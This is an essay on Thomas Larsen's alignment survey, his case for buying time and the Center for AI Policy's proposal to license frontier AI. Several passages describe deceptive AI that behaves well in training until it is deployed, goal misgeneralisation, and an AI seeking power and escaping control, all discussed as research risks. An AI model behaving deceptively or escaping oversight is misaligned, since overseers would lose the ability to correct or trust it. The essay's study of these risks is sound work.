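# Thomas Larsen: from surveying alignment research to AI policy and AI 2027

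## The 2022 survey of alignment research and the views behind it

Thomas Larsen is an AI safety researcher who began in technical work and later moved into policy and forecasting. He studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Michigan and did computer vision research there, according to the episode notes for the AGI Show podcast's *Technical alignment overview w/ Thomas Larsen*. In the summer of 2022 he joined SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, where his mentor was John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents. According to the programme's profile of him, MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he did a second cohort in winter 2023 under Nate Soares, did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took part in founding the Center for AI Policy, and then joined the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote the scenario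 *AI 2027*.

Before the programme he had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents that reason with imprecise probabilities. He told MATS he did so "because I liked math", and he had no view of his own about which parts of the subject mattered. By the end of that summer he had formed views on nearly everyone's work in technical alignment. He published them on 29 August 2022 in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022), a survey written with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with him.

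Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or humanity intend. Larsen was concerned with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. That same August he and several fellow scholars wrote *The Core of the Alignment Problem is* (2022), which divides the problem in two. Outer alignment means specifying what people value precisely enough to train a system on it. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to hold that goal rather than another that earned the same reward in training. A paper from David Krueger's group at Cambridge had already described a small example of inner misalignment. Researchers trained a program to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the program still went to the top right corner.

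The scholars concluded that the core of the problem was distribution shift, because a system has to keep to the right goal in situations unlike those of its training, which the cheese-seeking program failed to do. They also considered whether the core was deception. Training improves both a system's goals and its model of the world, and they expected the two to improve side by side. The system may then understand that it is in training before it has the intended goals. From that point, its best way to pursue the goals it has is to behave well until people deploy it, and training cannot correct a fault that never shows in behaviour. The argument's weak step is that it does not establish whether this understanding comes before good goals, and the scholars listed that order among the assumptions on which the whole view rests. They also described a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump from narrow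 to general ability. A system acting in the world keeps getting feedback on whether its plans work but none on whether its goals are what people meant, so the scholars expected its ability to carry over to new situations better than its goals.

### One question for every research agenda

The survey took about 75 hours. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it and Lifland 15%, and the opinions are Larsen's except where attributed to Lifland. Its table has 24 rows, ranging from single academics to whole companies, and lists the problem each works on, the approach and the number of people. Larsen and Lifland counted 100 people working on capabilities at OpenAI but only 30 alignment researchers, with 20 to 25 alignment researchers at DeepMind and 11 research staff at MIRI. Most entries give a summary, a guess at the motivation and a verdict. Larsen and Lifland described the verdicts as independent impressions,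 many of them easily overturned, and said their all-things-considered views were much less certain.

Larsen repeatedly asked how this work would keep a deep-learning system, a large neural network shaped by training, from ending up with the wrong internal goals.

The survey viewed the Alignment Research Center (ARC) favourably. ARC's project, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, starts from an AI called the predictor, which forecasts the state of the world and acts on the forecasts. ARC wants to train a second model, the reporter, to output what the predictor itself represents as true. This is difficult because people have to supply the training answers, and a reporter can score well by giving whatever a human would believe. If ARC solved this, developers could look for deceptive reasoning during training and either correct it or stop. Larsen doubted that a solution existed even in theory. He also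 recognised that training against the reporter's findings would push the predictor towards whatever the reporter misses, and that a reporter capable enough to do this work might itself be dangerous. He still ranked the project among the most promising approaches because success would deal with deception directly.

Larsen was pessimistic about Anthropic's interpretability research, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a network compute. He thought networks were hard to interpret mainly because of their size, so the method would fail on a network large enough for AGI. He said an example of networks becoming more interpretable with scale would change his mind. Anthropic's training of language models to be helpful, honest and harmless seemed to him to miss the core problems altogether. One commenter replied that Anthropic was also working on inner alignment but had not yet published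 the results.

Larsen's verdict on interpretability has held up only in part. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who have given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of lighter tools, which fits his doubt about the original programme. But they use those tools to look for hidden goals, which he wanted somebody to do.

OpenAI planned to train models on human ratings of their output, use AI assistants to help people rate work too complex to judge unaided, and eventually have a roughly aligned AGI help solve the rest of the alignment problem. Larsen objected that nearly all of this concerned outer alignment, and that a deceptive system would also earn good ratings. The plan also needed a slow takeoff, a gradual shift from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, because the AGI must not improve itself to superintelligence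 before it has helped solve the problem.

Yet he was enthusiastic about Conjecture, a London company that also hoped to automate alignment research, and he defended the apparent inconsistency in a footnote. Conjecture meant to use models trained only to predict text, while OpenAI's methods involved reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results and so, he thought, gives it goals of its own. He thought a hypothetical GPT-6 would be much more likely to be an existential risk if it were trained by reinforcement learning than if it were trained only to predict text.

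Larsen gave his warmest praise to MIRI's research on agent foundations, the mathematics of what goals and agency are. He called it "wonderful work" but did not expect it to connect with real systems before AGI arrived. He gave infra-Bayesianism, the theory he had been studying for pleasure a few months earlier, less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time. Still, he thought it was by far the most promising direction known if alignment turned out to need a formal understanding of AI systems.

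In his other verdicts too, Larsen considered a group's effect on timelines (the expected wait until AGI) as well as its technical work, so he could find its research promising and still think it did harm on balance. He wanted Anthropic to publish less of its interpretability work, because buying time was "just more important than knowing more about safety right now". He also asked why Anthropic could not share its findings on how performance grows with data and computing power privately with safety researchers. He found DeepMind's alignment work promising but was negative about the company as a whole, because he thought a company so close to AGI shortens timelines and worsens race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut safety work for fear of falling behind. He wrote that OpenAI's dominant effect was to advance capabilities.

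At ARC, Beth Barnes was building tests of whether language models could successfully seek power, so that laboratories would know when scaling up had become unsafe. Commenting on the project, Larsen put about a 70% chance on AGI's abilities jumping too fast for such tests to help. If they didn't, he wrote, the hard part would be getting laboratories to slow down in response to the results, which is a policy problem.

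### Corrections from the people described

The authors had published early hoping that readers would correct their mistakes, and readers did. Larsen had admitted that he knew little about the current work of DeepMind's safety team. Rohin Shah, a member of the team, replied with a list of projects on eliciting latent knowledge, oversight of systems too capable for people to check unaided, interpretability, inner alignment and the theory of agency. He said the team had no unified agenda, and a colleague of his provided the headcount. Thomas Woodside, who had worked at the Center for AI Safety since it began, said that its outreach was aimed at industry as well as universities and that its technical research went well beyond what the entry described. Larsen rewrote the entries on both organizations.

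Krueger called the near-absence of academic groups a glaring oversight and named his own group along with those of Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Sam Bowman. All four now have rows in the table. In the argument that followed, one participant said they had spent two hours on academic papers and found the work easy to summarise but the motives hard to make out. Another replied that the community should judge research by its technical content, not its motives. The objection concerns the survey's method, because an entry built around "why" will favour people who explain their motives on the same forums as the authors.

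Other researchers have since surveyed the field every year. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) added critiques and funders to each entry. By the third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the list had grown from about 200 links to about 800 and had a top-level section for the kind of model evaluation that Barnes had been starting.

### Probabilities and timelines

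Larsen and Lifland agreed on many of the verdicts while holding quite different forecasts.

| Question | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AGI | about 70% | about 45% |
| Median wait until AGI | about 10 years | about 25–30 years |
| Deep learning scales up to AGI | about 95% | over 80% |
| A future dominated by suffering | under 1% | about 5% |
| First safe AGI needs over a year of extra development | about 80% | no figure |

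These are rough personal credences that neither man derived from a model, but they explain much of the survey. Because Larsen put 95% on deep learning, he saw little use in Stuart Russell's proposal at Berkeley, in which an AI stays uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them. He could not see how to get a trained network to care about human wishes at all. He said his doubts about mathematical theory depended on the ten-year median, and that more time would make him a lot more optimistic. Lifland said his longer timelines were probably why he rated Conjecture's work on research method more highly than Larsen did.

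Some readers disputed how Larsen and Lifland used the numbers. Larsen used the gap between 70% and under 1% to set aside research on preventing astronomical suffering. A commenter replied that an outcome seventy times less likely may be several orders of magnitude worse, in which case comparing probabilities is not enough to set that research aside. Lifland judged the research organisation Ought, his former employer, by multiplying three conditional guesses. He gave a 10% chance that its step-by-step method of supervising AI would be competitive, a 3% chance that the method would then be much safer, and a 1% chance that Ought would then build AGI or strongly influence whoever did, for a total of 0.003%. Another reader observed that the last condition, influence over whoever builds AGI, applies to every alignment group.

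### "Thomas's Alignment Big Picture"

In an appendix to the survey, Larsen set out the reasoning that he said led to most of his opinions. He accepted most of two well-known arguments that AI takeover is the likely default, Ajeya Cotra's on how ordinary training could lead to it and Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect ruin. He concluded that for AGI to go well, many organisations would have to refrain from building it until someone had solved alignment, even though they stood to gain money and status from it and most people in the field did not take the danger seriously.

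Larsen called anything that moved the world off that course a pivotal act. At MIRI the term usually meant a single drastic act, such as using an AI to melt the world's graphics processors. Larsen used it much more broadly, to include any act with a large positive effect on the world a billion years from now, or many small acts that together had such an effect. He rejected violent pivotal acts, such as destroying a rival laboratory, arguing that violence is wrong, that intending it would wreck cooperation, and that an AGI released for such a purpose could easily disempower humanity.

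A pivotal act might be possible without AI, for instance by transforming the world's governments. Larsen thought this would be really hard. If it was feasible, though, he believed that safety researchers should stop their research and work on it, because safety research usually advances capabilities somewhat and stopping would itself gain time, as long as the researchers did not work on capabilities instead.

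Otherwise an AI has to help, and that AI must be aligned. Larsen used the term "alignment tax" for the extra research, engineering and computing needed to make a system aligned as well as capable. These requirements must be small enough for somebody to meet, whoever builds the first AGI must actually meet them, and both things must happen before a catastrophe. Technical research mostly serves to lower the tax. Larsen estimated an 80% chance that the tax would include more than a year of development, which makes the second condition demanding because the leading developer would have to hold back for over a year while its rivals caught up.

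Larsen's last premise was that the AI safety community was growing exponentially and would continue to until AGI, so most safety research would happen shortly before AGI arrived. If a field doubled every year, a one-year delay would add about as much research as all the earlier years together. He therefore thought it very important to delay AGI, and he was usually unenthusiastic about work that advanced capabilities, even when it helped safety more.

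He said this conclusion would change if AGI arrived by some route other than scaling up current methods, or if alignment needed long serial thought, so that ten researchers working for one year each could not replace one researcher working for ten. The second possibility weakens the argument from headcount, although a delay would still give the single researcher more years. The conclusion depends more on the premise that misalignment is the likely default, which Shah, who now leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, rejects. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely and said he knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that it happens by default. If he is right, a year's delay would help much less.

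Larsen ends his appendix by claiming that technical alignment is a major bottleneck if the world has to align an AGI, and that cooperation to slow AI down is necessary either way. He still went on to do technical research at MIRI, though the appendix already contained reasons to leave such work. In November 2022, he argued in a new essay that more people should move from research to buying time.

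## The case for buying time instead of technical research

Larsen wrote *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022) with Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez, who had recently run a one-day strategy retreat with a few people from AI laboratories. The essay appeared on 5 November under Wasil's forum name. In its opening, the three explain that a few months earlier they had been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They now thought that more alignment researchers should try to lengthen timelines, make AI laboratories more worried about catastrophe and give them concrete things to do about it.

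The three assumed that somebody would probably develop AGI in 5 to 15 years, that alignment was unlikely to happen by default, and that current approaches would probably fail. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working on buying time and recommended raising that to 40 to 60%. For people who recruit and organise others in the field, they recommended 20 to 40%, up from about 10%. They advised researchers with promising ideas about the core of the problem to keep working on them.

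Much of the work they had in mind was technical. They praised Lauro Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralisation, the source of the cheese-seeking program, because it turned a theoretical worry into an experiment that machine-learning researchers could inspect. They also praised Beth Barnes's tests for dangerous abilities, which might persuade several laboratories to slow down at once. Larsen was now backing a project that he had estimated in August would probably fail. One commenter thought the definition of buying time was so broad that it already covered close to half the field, which makes it hard to know how large a shift the essay proposed.

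### The arithmetic of delay

The central argument is that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. Suppose there are N researchers, each doing w units of work a year, and T years remain until AGI. One person who does research for the whole period contributes wT. If the same person instead delays AGI by d years, the field gains about Nwd. These contributions are equal when d = T/N.

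If, for example, there were 300 researchers and ten years left, d would be one thirtieth of a year, so a delay of about 12 days would match one average researcher's entire output.

Linch, a commenter on Akash's copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this leaves out how little delay one person might produce. Linch recalled an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities. If an average person working for delay cancels out the work of one average capabilities researcher, progress slows by one part in 30,000. That adds up to about three hours over ten years, a hundredth of the delay needed to break even.

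The argument therefore works only if each person who switches slows AI at least as much as removing a hundred ordinary capabilities researchers would. Larsen and colleagues believed that people could do better. In a footnote, they estimated that an hour of a researcher's time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. Using the illustrative figures above and ignoring the quality adjustment, that means each person would delay AI by 18 to 60 days, equivalent to removing 150 to 500 capabilities researchers. They called the calculation rough but conservative, and said they would post it after revising it.

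A few people can have that much leverage because their decisions affect the whole field. The essay's example is Google's language model PaLM, which ran about 15% faster because its layers worked in parallel. If nobody had published that idea, PaLM would probably have been slower. A person who changed one laboratory's publication policy could therefore slow the work of thousands of other people. But this argument applies to a few well-placed people, and it does not show that half of all alignment researchers could do the same.

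Another commenter, Emrik, defended the simple version. Emrik argued that the number of capabilities researchers cancels out of the comparison, because they also make alignment research less likely to succeed in time. Linch replied that the two kinds of work face different resistance. If aligning an AI were as easy as installing a free software package, laboratories would gladly do it, but asking them to hold off on AGI goes against the interests of everyone whose living depends on it. Linch's argument is stronger, because the 12-day figure measures how much delay would be enough, not how hard each day of delay is to get. Emrik had at first called the multiplier argument probably the most important thing they had read on the forum, but later became substantially less optimistic about it.

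The essay's argument from comparative advantage strengthens the case somewhat. Larsen and his colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher therefore gives up little by leaving research, and any delay they achieve also gives the best researchers more time. They expected skill at buying time to vary less, and thought a typical SERI MATS scholar, for example, could write a paper like Langosco's but could not invent a new research agenda. Emrik doubted that skill at buying time varies less, because it depends on social influence, which a few people have in very large amounts. Larsen and his colleagues also acknowledged that good evaluations might require rarer talent than some interpretability experiments.

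### Why a year near the end is worth more

Larsen and colleagues distinguished between slowing AI now and pausing it just before AGI. Delaying AGI by a year in either way gives alignment researchers an extra year to work when there are more of them and they understand the problem better. It also allows more time for research that needs long serial thought.

A late pause has two further advantages. Researchers would know which architecture and training method they had to make safe, and could test their ideas on systems close to the ones that mattered. They would also have capable AI assistants, which, according to the essay, might make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. On the illustrative figures, this would reduce the break-even delay from 12 days to between 1 and 2.5 days. According to the essay, this holds only if the assistants help alignment more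 than they help capabilities, or if people can hold capabilities back once the assistants exist.

A commenter called Mau pointed out that "buying time" covers two kinds of delay that can conflict. If only the careful laboratories slow down now, they use up the lead that would have let them pause at the end. Mau wanted the essay to concentrate on rules and agreements that would hold during that final period. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, has since made the related point that people who want AI to go well can build up more resources if the critical period comes later.

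The essay's remaining reason was that work to buy time also has other benefits. A laboratory that takes the danger seriously should be willing to accept a higher alignment tax. The three authors thought that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, there was only about a 20% chance that the company would use any given one of the safety measures that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, had described for that case.

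### Who should do the persuading

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also wanted more time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought buying time was among the best options for his own work, but he predicted in a comment on Larsen and colleagues' essay that the world would be a lot worse if more people followed its advice.

Habryka worried most that outreach would harm the people doing it. He thought a community that spends its time on something close to political advocacy is tempted to exaggerate or lie, and that young people who start out by convincing others never learn to examine the arguments honestly. He also expected much of the outreach to backfire, because people who hear that AGI will be enormously powerful often want to help build it, and a vague concern for safety easily turns into a fight over who controls the technology. He added that attempts to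 fit alignment into machine-learning papers had produced bad papers and left readers believing that OpenAI had already aligned its language models.

One reader asked why the community should not sacrifice a little integrity to win political power when the world was at stake. Habryka answered that if takeoff was slow, the world would become at least as tumultuous as during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the community would then need sound judgement most. He added that people stop trusting each other when they see each other reason badly. He also said that somebody still had to solve alignment, and that he had watched clever people working on it persuade themselves to do capabilities research.

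*Ways to buy time*, which Larsen and his co-authors published a week later, agreed with many of Habryka's concerns. It said these projects would work only if people carried them out extremely well, and that anyone attempting them had to be able to notice when their work was bringing AGI closer or clouding their own thinking. These requirements are hard to reconcile with moving up to 60% of a field. The post partly addressed this by sending most people to the safer technical projects. It suggested that one or two very competent teams would be enough to organise meetings between laboratories, while five or more could work on demonstrating alignment failures in existing models.

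Rohin Shah thought even this was too optimistic. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument that he did not find clearly flawed. They often could not explain why a larger version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, would not keep doing what its users wanted. Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a case that met his standard. He therefore expected large-scale outreach to spread mostly bad arguments, and the best he could say for it was that a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" might slow AI down. He also expected the most widely shared demonstration of an alignment failure to be inaccurate. He liked several of the other proposals, such as safety standards for laboratories, but thought the way to carry them out was to join a laboratory's safety or governance team.

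One man's judgments of nineteen informal conversations are weak evidence for a worldwide figure. But the conversations are directly relevant to the essay's weakest assumption, that a typical junior researcher can persuade experts.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that the essay read like AI governance and AI strategy reinvented under a new name by people who had not looked at existing work in those fields. The essay had partly conceded this in a disclaimer that some of its ideas might already be widespread among people who work on governance. Kulveit also wrote that anyone the essay could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for the work, and that an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one could easily do harm.

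### Slowing the careful laboratories

Larsen thought a stronger objection than any of these was that a less careful developer might build AGI first if the laboratories most likely to listen slowed down. Those laboratories were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others.

Larsen and colleagues guessed that these laboratories were more than six months ahead of such competitors, though they said the guess depended heavily on timelines. They preferred measures that would slow everyone, such as a general reduction in publishing, and hoped that outside audits would become so normal that talented people would refuse to work for a company without them. They were willing to accept a lower chance that the right people built AGI in exchange for a better chance that somebody solved alignment, because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution at all.

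Larsen expected a safe AGI to need an extra year or more of development. If the leading laboratories had a lead of little more than six months and paused alone, they would lose that lead well before finishing the work. Slowing the careful laboratories therefore helps only if their rivals slow down as well, or if most of the delay comes from measures that apply to the whole field.

### The debate with John Wentworth

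Larsen's mentor John Wentworth later debated the essay with him in a discussion that Wasil moderated. Wentworth judged social strategies by asking which specific people should take which specific actions. He said that someone selling software to hospitals, for example, should find out who makes the purchasing decision at each hospital and approach that person instead of buying advertisements. The essay had made him picture people spreading the word about AI risk at random. He thought 80% of the value lay in identifying and reaching the people who make the key decisions, and warned that they are often not a company's nominal leaders.

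Larsen fully agreed that targeted work was much more effective per unit of effort. He also accepted that he was probably making what Wentworth called the "epsilon fallacy", settling for a tiny improvement when the same effort could have produced a larger one. When Wentworth pressed him for decisions that mattered, he named what architecture and scale to use, whether to deploy a model inside or outside the company, and whether to coordinate with rivals when AGI was close.

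Larsen still defended talking to ordinary employees. He believed that OpenAI had only about a hundred of them, few of them far removed from the leadership, and that good arguments would spread. He also expected the most important decisions to come up inside the company, in circumstances no outsider could predict. He illustrated this with a story in which a junior employee monitoring a training run sees a model becoming vastly superhuman within a day and stops the run. OpenAI's leaders warn DeepMind, both companies stop scaling, and they use the roughly human-level AI they already have to solve alignment before anyone catches up.

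Wentworth doubted that companies work like this. He thought organisations of more than about a hundred people are almost never sane, because nobody can follow everyone else's work and staff are rewarded for whatever is easy to see. If a product had to pass a safety evaluation before release, he expected employees to game the evaluation. Larsen replied that if everyone knew that training too large a model would kill them all, each person would have their own reason to be careful. He conceded that gaming would be an even worse problem for evaluations meant to coordinate several laboratories.

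His most concrete request was better received. The main thing he wanted OpenAI to do right away was stop publishing its capabilities research, although he did not expect it to. Wentworth observed that such a rule is hard to game because anyone can see when a company has published an advance.

They ended by discussing Elon Musk, one of the first prominent people to become convinced that AI was an existential danger. As Wentworth told it, Musk decided that the problem was too little access to AGI and helped fund OpenAI to share the technology widely, which may have done more harm than all the community's other outreach had done good. Habryka had feared that outreach would backfire in this way. Larsen agreed that convincing people of the danger could do harm as well as good, and said this was a reason to concentrate on the laboratories already racing towards AGI. He thought it would be really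 good for the world if the major projects merged into one. The combined project would have more talent and computing power, so humanity could build AGI sooner, but he expected that AGI would actually be built later because the project would have no rival to beat. He did not discuss who would control it.

*Ways to buy time* had already suggested a small step in that direction. It proposed that more laboratories make the promise in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with another project that comes close to AGI and to assist it instead.

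### Why not pursue the pivotal act directly?

In a later short post, Larsen drew on the case for buying time to ask what technical researchers should aim for. He claimed that safety work should have one of two goals. The more ambitious is an AI that holds humanity's values so completely that people could safely let it run the world, and he thought almost nobody was working on that. The other is a limited AI that contributes to a pivotal act or a pivotal process. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an earlier post on the same forum, describes a pivotal process as a change of course that many people and institutions achieve together, with less extreme risk-taking than a single drastic act.

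Larsen asked people with the more limited aim why they did not work to bring about the act or process themselves. They usually answered that it is too difficult for humans. He replied that the AI must then be very capable, and that it has a reason to seek power and escape because its goals are not quite humanity's. The plan works, he argued, only while the AI is clever enough for the job and too absorbed in it to think about anything else. Once it starts to reflect on its own goals, people lose control. He therefore considered alignment research a particularly difficult pivotal act to assign to an AI.

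This argument weakens the essay's claim that a year near the end would be very valuable, which rested partly on AI assistants speeding up alignment research. The happy ending of his story in the debate also depended on such assistants. Weaker assistants that help human researchers may be safe enough, but the more of the research they take over, the more they resemble the system he warned about.

Not everyone would accept delay alone as a goal, either. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, another forum post, criticizes the stretching of the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Under the stricter meaning, buying time is only preparation, and someone still has to use that time to make the world safe.

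The most direct way to achieve a pivotal process without AI is through governments, as Larsen had recognised in his "Big Picture", but the essay hardly discusses them. Its plans concern laboratories and machine-learning researchers, and Larsen and his co-authors admitted that they had little experience with the governance community and even less with thinking about government action. Mau thought this was a serious omission, because antitrust law might forbid the agreements they hoped laboratories would make, and only a government could change that law or restrain a company that ignored every appeal. Mau added that people who dismissed government as hopeless had mostly learned about it from the news.

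## The Center for AI Policy and its proposal to license frontier AI

On 28 August 2023, Larsen announced the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group that wanted Congress to create a new regulator, in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*. Less than ten months earlier, he had published an essay about buying time that concentrated on laboratories and hardly discussed government. The Center's first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. Larsen was chief executive and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, was legislative director. Olivia Jimenez, a co-author of the essay, soon became chief of staff. Green-Lowe later wrote that the original team of four were all volunteers with no political experience.

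In the launch post, Larsen argued that preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to stop unsafe AI development for several years. To do that, a government would need to have already secured computing resources, understood the risks and prepared to shut projects down. He wanted to build this "stop button" before it was needed. He also thought Congress was open to AI legislation at the time. He wrote that other governance groups were developing ideas and saving their influence for later, while the Center would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately.

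The Center also meant to tell lawmakers plainly that it was worried about extinction, but it soon softened this message a little. In a second announcement that autumn, it described itself as upfront about catastrophic risk and willing to discuss many other dangers, and it no longer mentioned extinction or a stop button.

### What the law would do

The proposed law had four parts. Larsen explained most of them in an 18 October 2023 letter to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president.

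The first was hardware monitoring. Building a powerful AI system requires a great deal of computing power, which is hard to obtain, so Larsen proposed a registry of advanced AI chips that would record each chip's owner, location, purpose and cluster size. The second was licensing. A company would need a licence before developing or deploying a new frontier model, and the regulator would decide whether the company's safety and security plans were adequate for the risks of misuse and misalignment.

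The third part was strict liability, under which a developer whose system caused severe harm would have to pay damages even if nobody could show that it had been careless. Finally, the regulator would have emergency powers to order one company to stop, or to declare a general moratorium that the president and eventually Congress could confirm. These powers depend on the registry, because the regulator could not tell whether everyone had obeyed without knowing who has the chips.

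### Where to draw the line

To determine which models would need a licence, the Center first defined frontier AI as any model that met at least one of several criteria. These included its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), the cost of training it, the amount of training data, and a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

Larsen wrote that he had deliberately set the 70% threshold well below the point at which a model could cause a catastrophe, and that probably no existing model could cause one. Developers would need a licence before training a model, when they cannot yet reliably predict what it will be able to do, so the definition had to cover any model that might turn out to be dangerous. Larsen wrote that it described the models over which the government "has legal authority", not those the government would restrict.

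He chose 70% because Meta's Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%. Regulating weaker models seemed pointless to him, because anyone could download Llama 2 instead. He thought somebody might plausibly turn a stronger model into something dangerous. He also considered what would happen if the world tried to halt all AI development. People could still make progress by building on the best open model, so he wanted the government to keep its ability to stop that model from improving.

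Critics on LessWrong replied that the threshold was already out of date. One pointed out that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 scored above 70%, and another that the data limit, one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), would cover nearly every language model released in the previous six months. A search for Llama 2 on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, returned 3,276 results, and the critic who ran it thought each would need government review. The critics were especially annoyed because the Center had said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

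Larsen conceded several points. He dropped the data test and said existing open models would be exempt. He planned tiers under which developers of less worrying models would only have to report them, and a fast track for models that met the definition but were clearly safe. He also rewrote the disputed claim to say that the law would currently affect only a few laboratories "and people working with their models". A critic replied that the second group included many thousands of people, since the most popular version of Llama 2 alone had more than 500,000 downloads.

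These concessions did not resolve a deeper problem that another commenter raised. If a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) would produce a dangerous model with today's methods, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year, then after ten years they will be about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as efficient and 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough. To keep working, the limit would therefore have to fall until it covered ordinary developers. The commenter advised the Center to admit this and to propose a limit that halved each year. Other readers wanted the limit to rise with the state of the art, which would spare small developers but also release models from oversight just because somebody else had built a better one.

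Much of the dispute was about how the regulator would behave. One critic predicted that an agency with thousands of harmless models to review would either approve everything without looking or become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish. Larsen's fast track is a reasonable answer only if officials can recognise a harmless model quickly. Another participant suspected that many critics objected to the thresholds because they did not believe AI was likely to cause a catastrophe.

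### Acting alone

Someone in the same discussion asked Larsen about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic group is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it would do harm.

Larsen said he had talked to many people in AI governance before the launch, partly for this reason. He accepted that the project might do damage by clashing with other groups' work, making political blunders or polarising the debate over AI, and said some senior people he had consulted were "bearish on the project" for these reasons. He said the Center was taking advice from people with experience in Washington and trying to be cautious. Consulting sceptics does not remove the problem if an optimist then goes ahead anyway, though Larsen did disclose their doubts.

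### A pause needs something to follow it

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI development. In his contribution, *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (2023), Larsen said he was giving his personal opinions and was not advocating an immediate pause.

He argued that if only the largest training runs were paused, companies would keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, then start much larger runs when the pause ended. He expected a six-month pause to do little more than delay runs already scheduled. A year-long pause might slow AI slightly, but would end in a large jump in capability. He thought the jump would not quite make up the lost ground, because successful models attract the money for the next ones. He believed only a pause that lasted until developers had robust safety measures would really help, and that the world did not yet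 have the institutions to maintain one.

Larsen estimated that the computing power needed to build dangerous AI was falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the amount available to laboratories was growing about fourfold. Together these trends bring laboratories ten times closer to the danger point each year. A regulator would have to tighten the limit on unmonitored clusters about a hundredfold in five years to keep the largest one below the falling requirement. Larsen put the chance of AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20%.

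He wanted regulation to begin in the United States, which had a substantial lead, and then spread to other countries as they approached the danger point. An international agency, which he compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards for national regulators. It would also pay for many kinds of safety research at once, because he did not think any single approach was sure to succeed.

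The commenter tlevin explained why the jump after a pause might matter more than the delay before it. Safety research may be most productive when AI is close to the danger point, as Larsen had argued in 2022. A pause followed by a jump could therefore give researchers more years overall but fewer of the most valuable ones. The size of the jump would depend on whether chipmakers responded to the pause by cancelling new factories. Greg Colbourn, who favoured a pause, replied that nobody was seriously proposing one with a fixed end date, so Larsen's objection did not apply to the pause its supporters wanted.

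Larsen himself had listed objections to a regulator, including incompetence and capture by industry. To prevent capture, he proposed conflict-of-interest rules and a public-interest section within the agency to oversee it. A reader called Larks warned that an administration could write its political preferences into the definition of safety, so that only firms allied to it could run large models. Such rules would not address that danger. Larsen did not reply in that discussion.

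### The trouble with "effective FLOP"

Larsen's tenfold figure used effective compute, often called effective FLOP, which multiplies the computing power used in training by a factor for better algorithms. In a later post, which he said came mainly out of conversations with Eli Lifland, Larsen argued that this unit was too ambiguous to be the basis for a legal threshold. A critic of the Center's definition had recommended it for that purpose. A fixed limit on effective FLOP automatically tightens as algorithms improve, so it seems to solve the problem of efficiency gains.

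The multiplier depends on the test researchers use to measure improvement. They often test how well a model predicts text, but asking a model to reason step by step does not improve that score, even though it can make the model much better at practical tasks. The multiplier also depends on the model's size. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, improve with scale in a way that LSTMs, an older design, do not. If an LSTM's score stops rising at a certain size, it might need a million times more computing power to match a transformer that is only slightly better.

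AI labs were already using effective compute in their safety policies. OpenAI had promised to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, but had not defined the term. Anthropic had defined it, but Larsen thought its definition did not specify the baseline techniques or the scale.

He suggested using test scores directly. A laboratory could run a cheap test often and carry out a thorough evaluation each time the score rose by, say, five percentage points. Developers could game such a test, but he pointed out that they could also game effective FLOP, which also depends on a test. His proposal brings back the kind of measure that critics had attacked in the Center's first definition, but it is easier to defend here because a badly chosen score would only lead to an unnecessary evaluation, not a legal duty to obtain a licence.

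### The model bill

The Center published a full model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) names Green-Lowe as executive director, and he later said he was responsible for writing and editing the bill.

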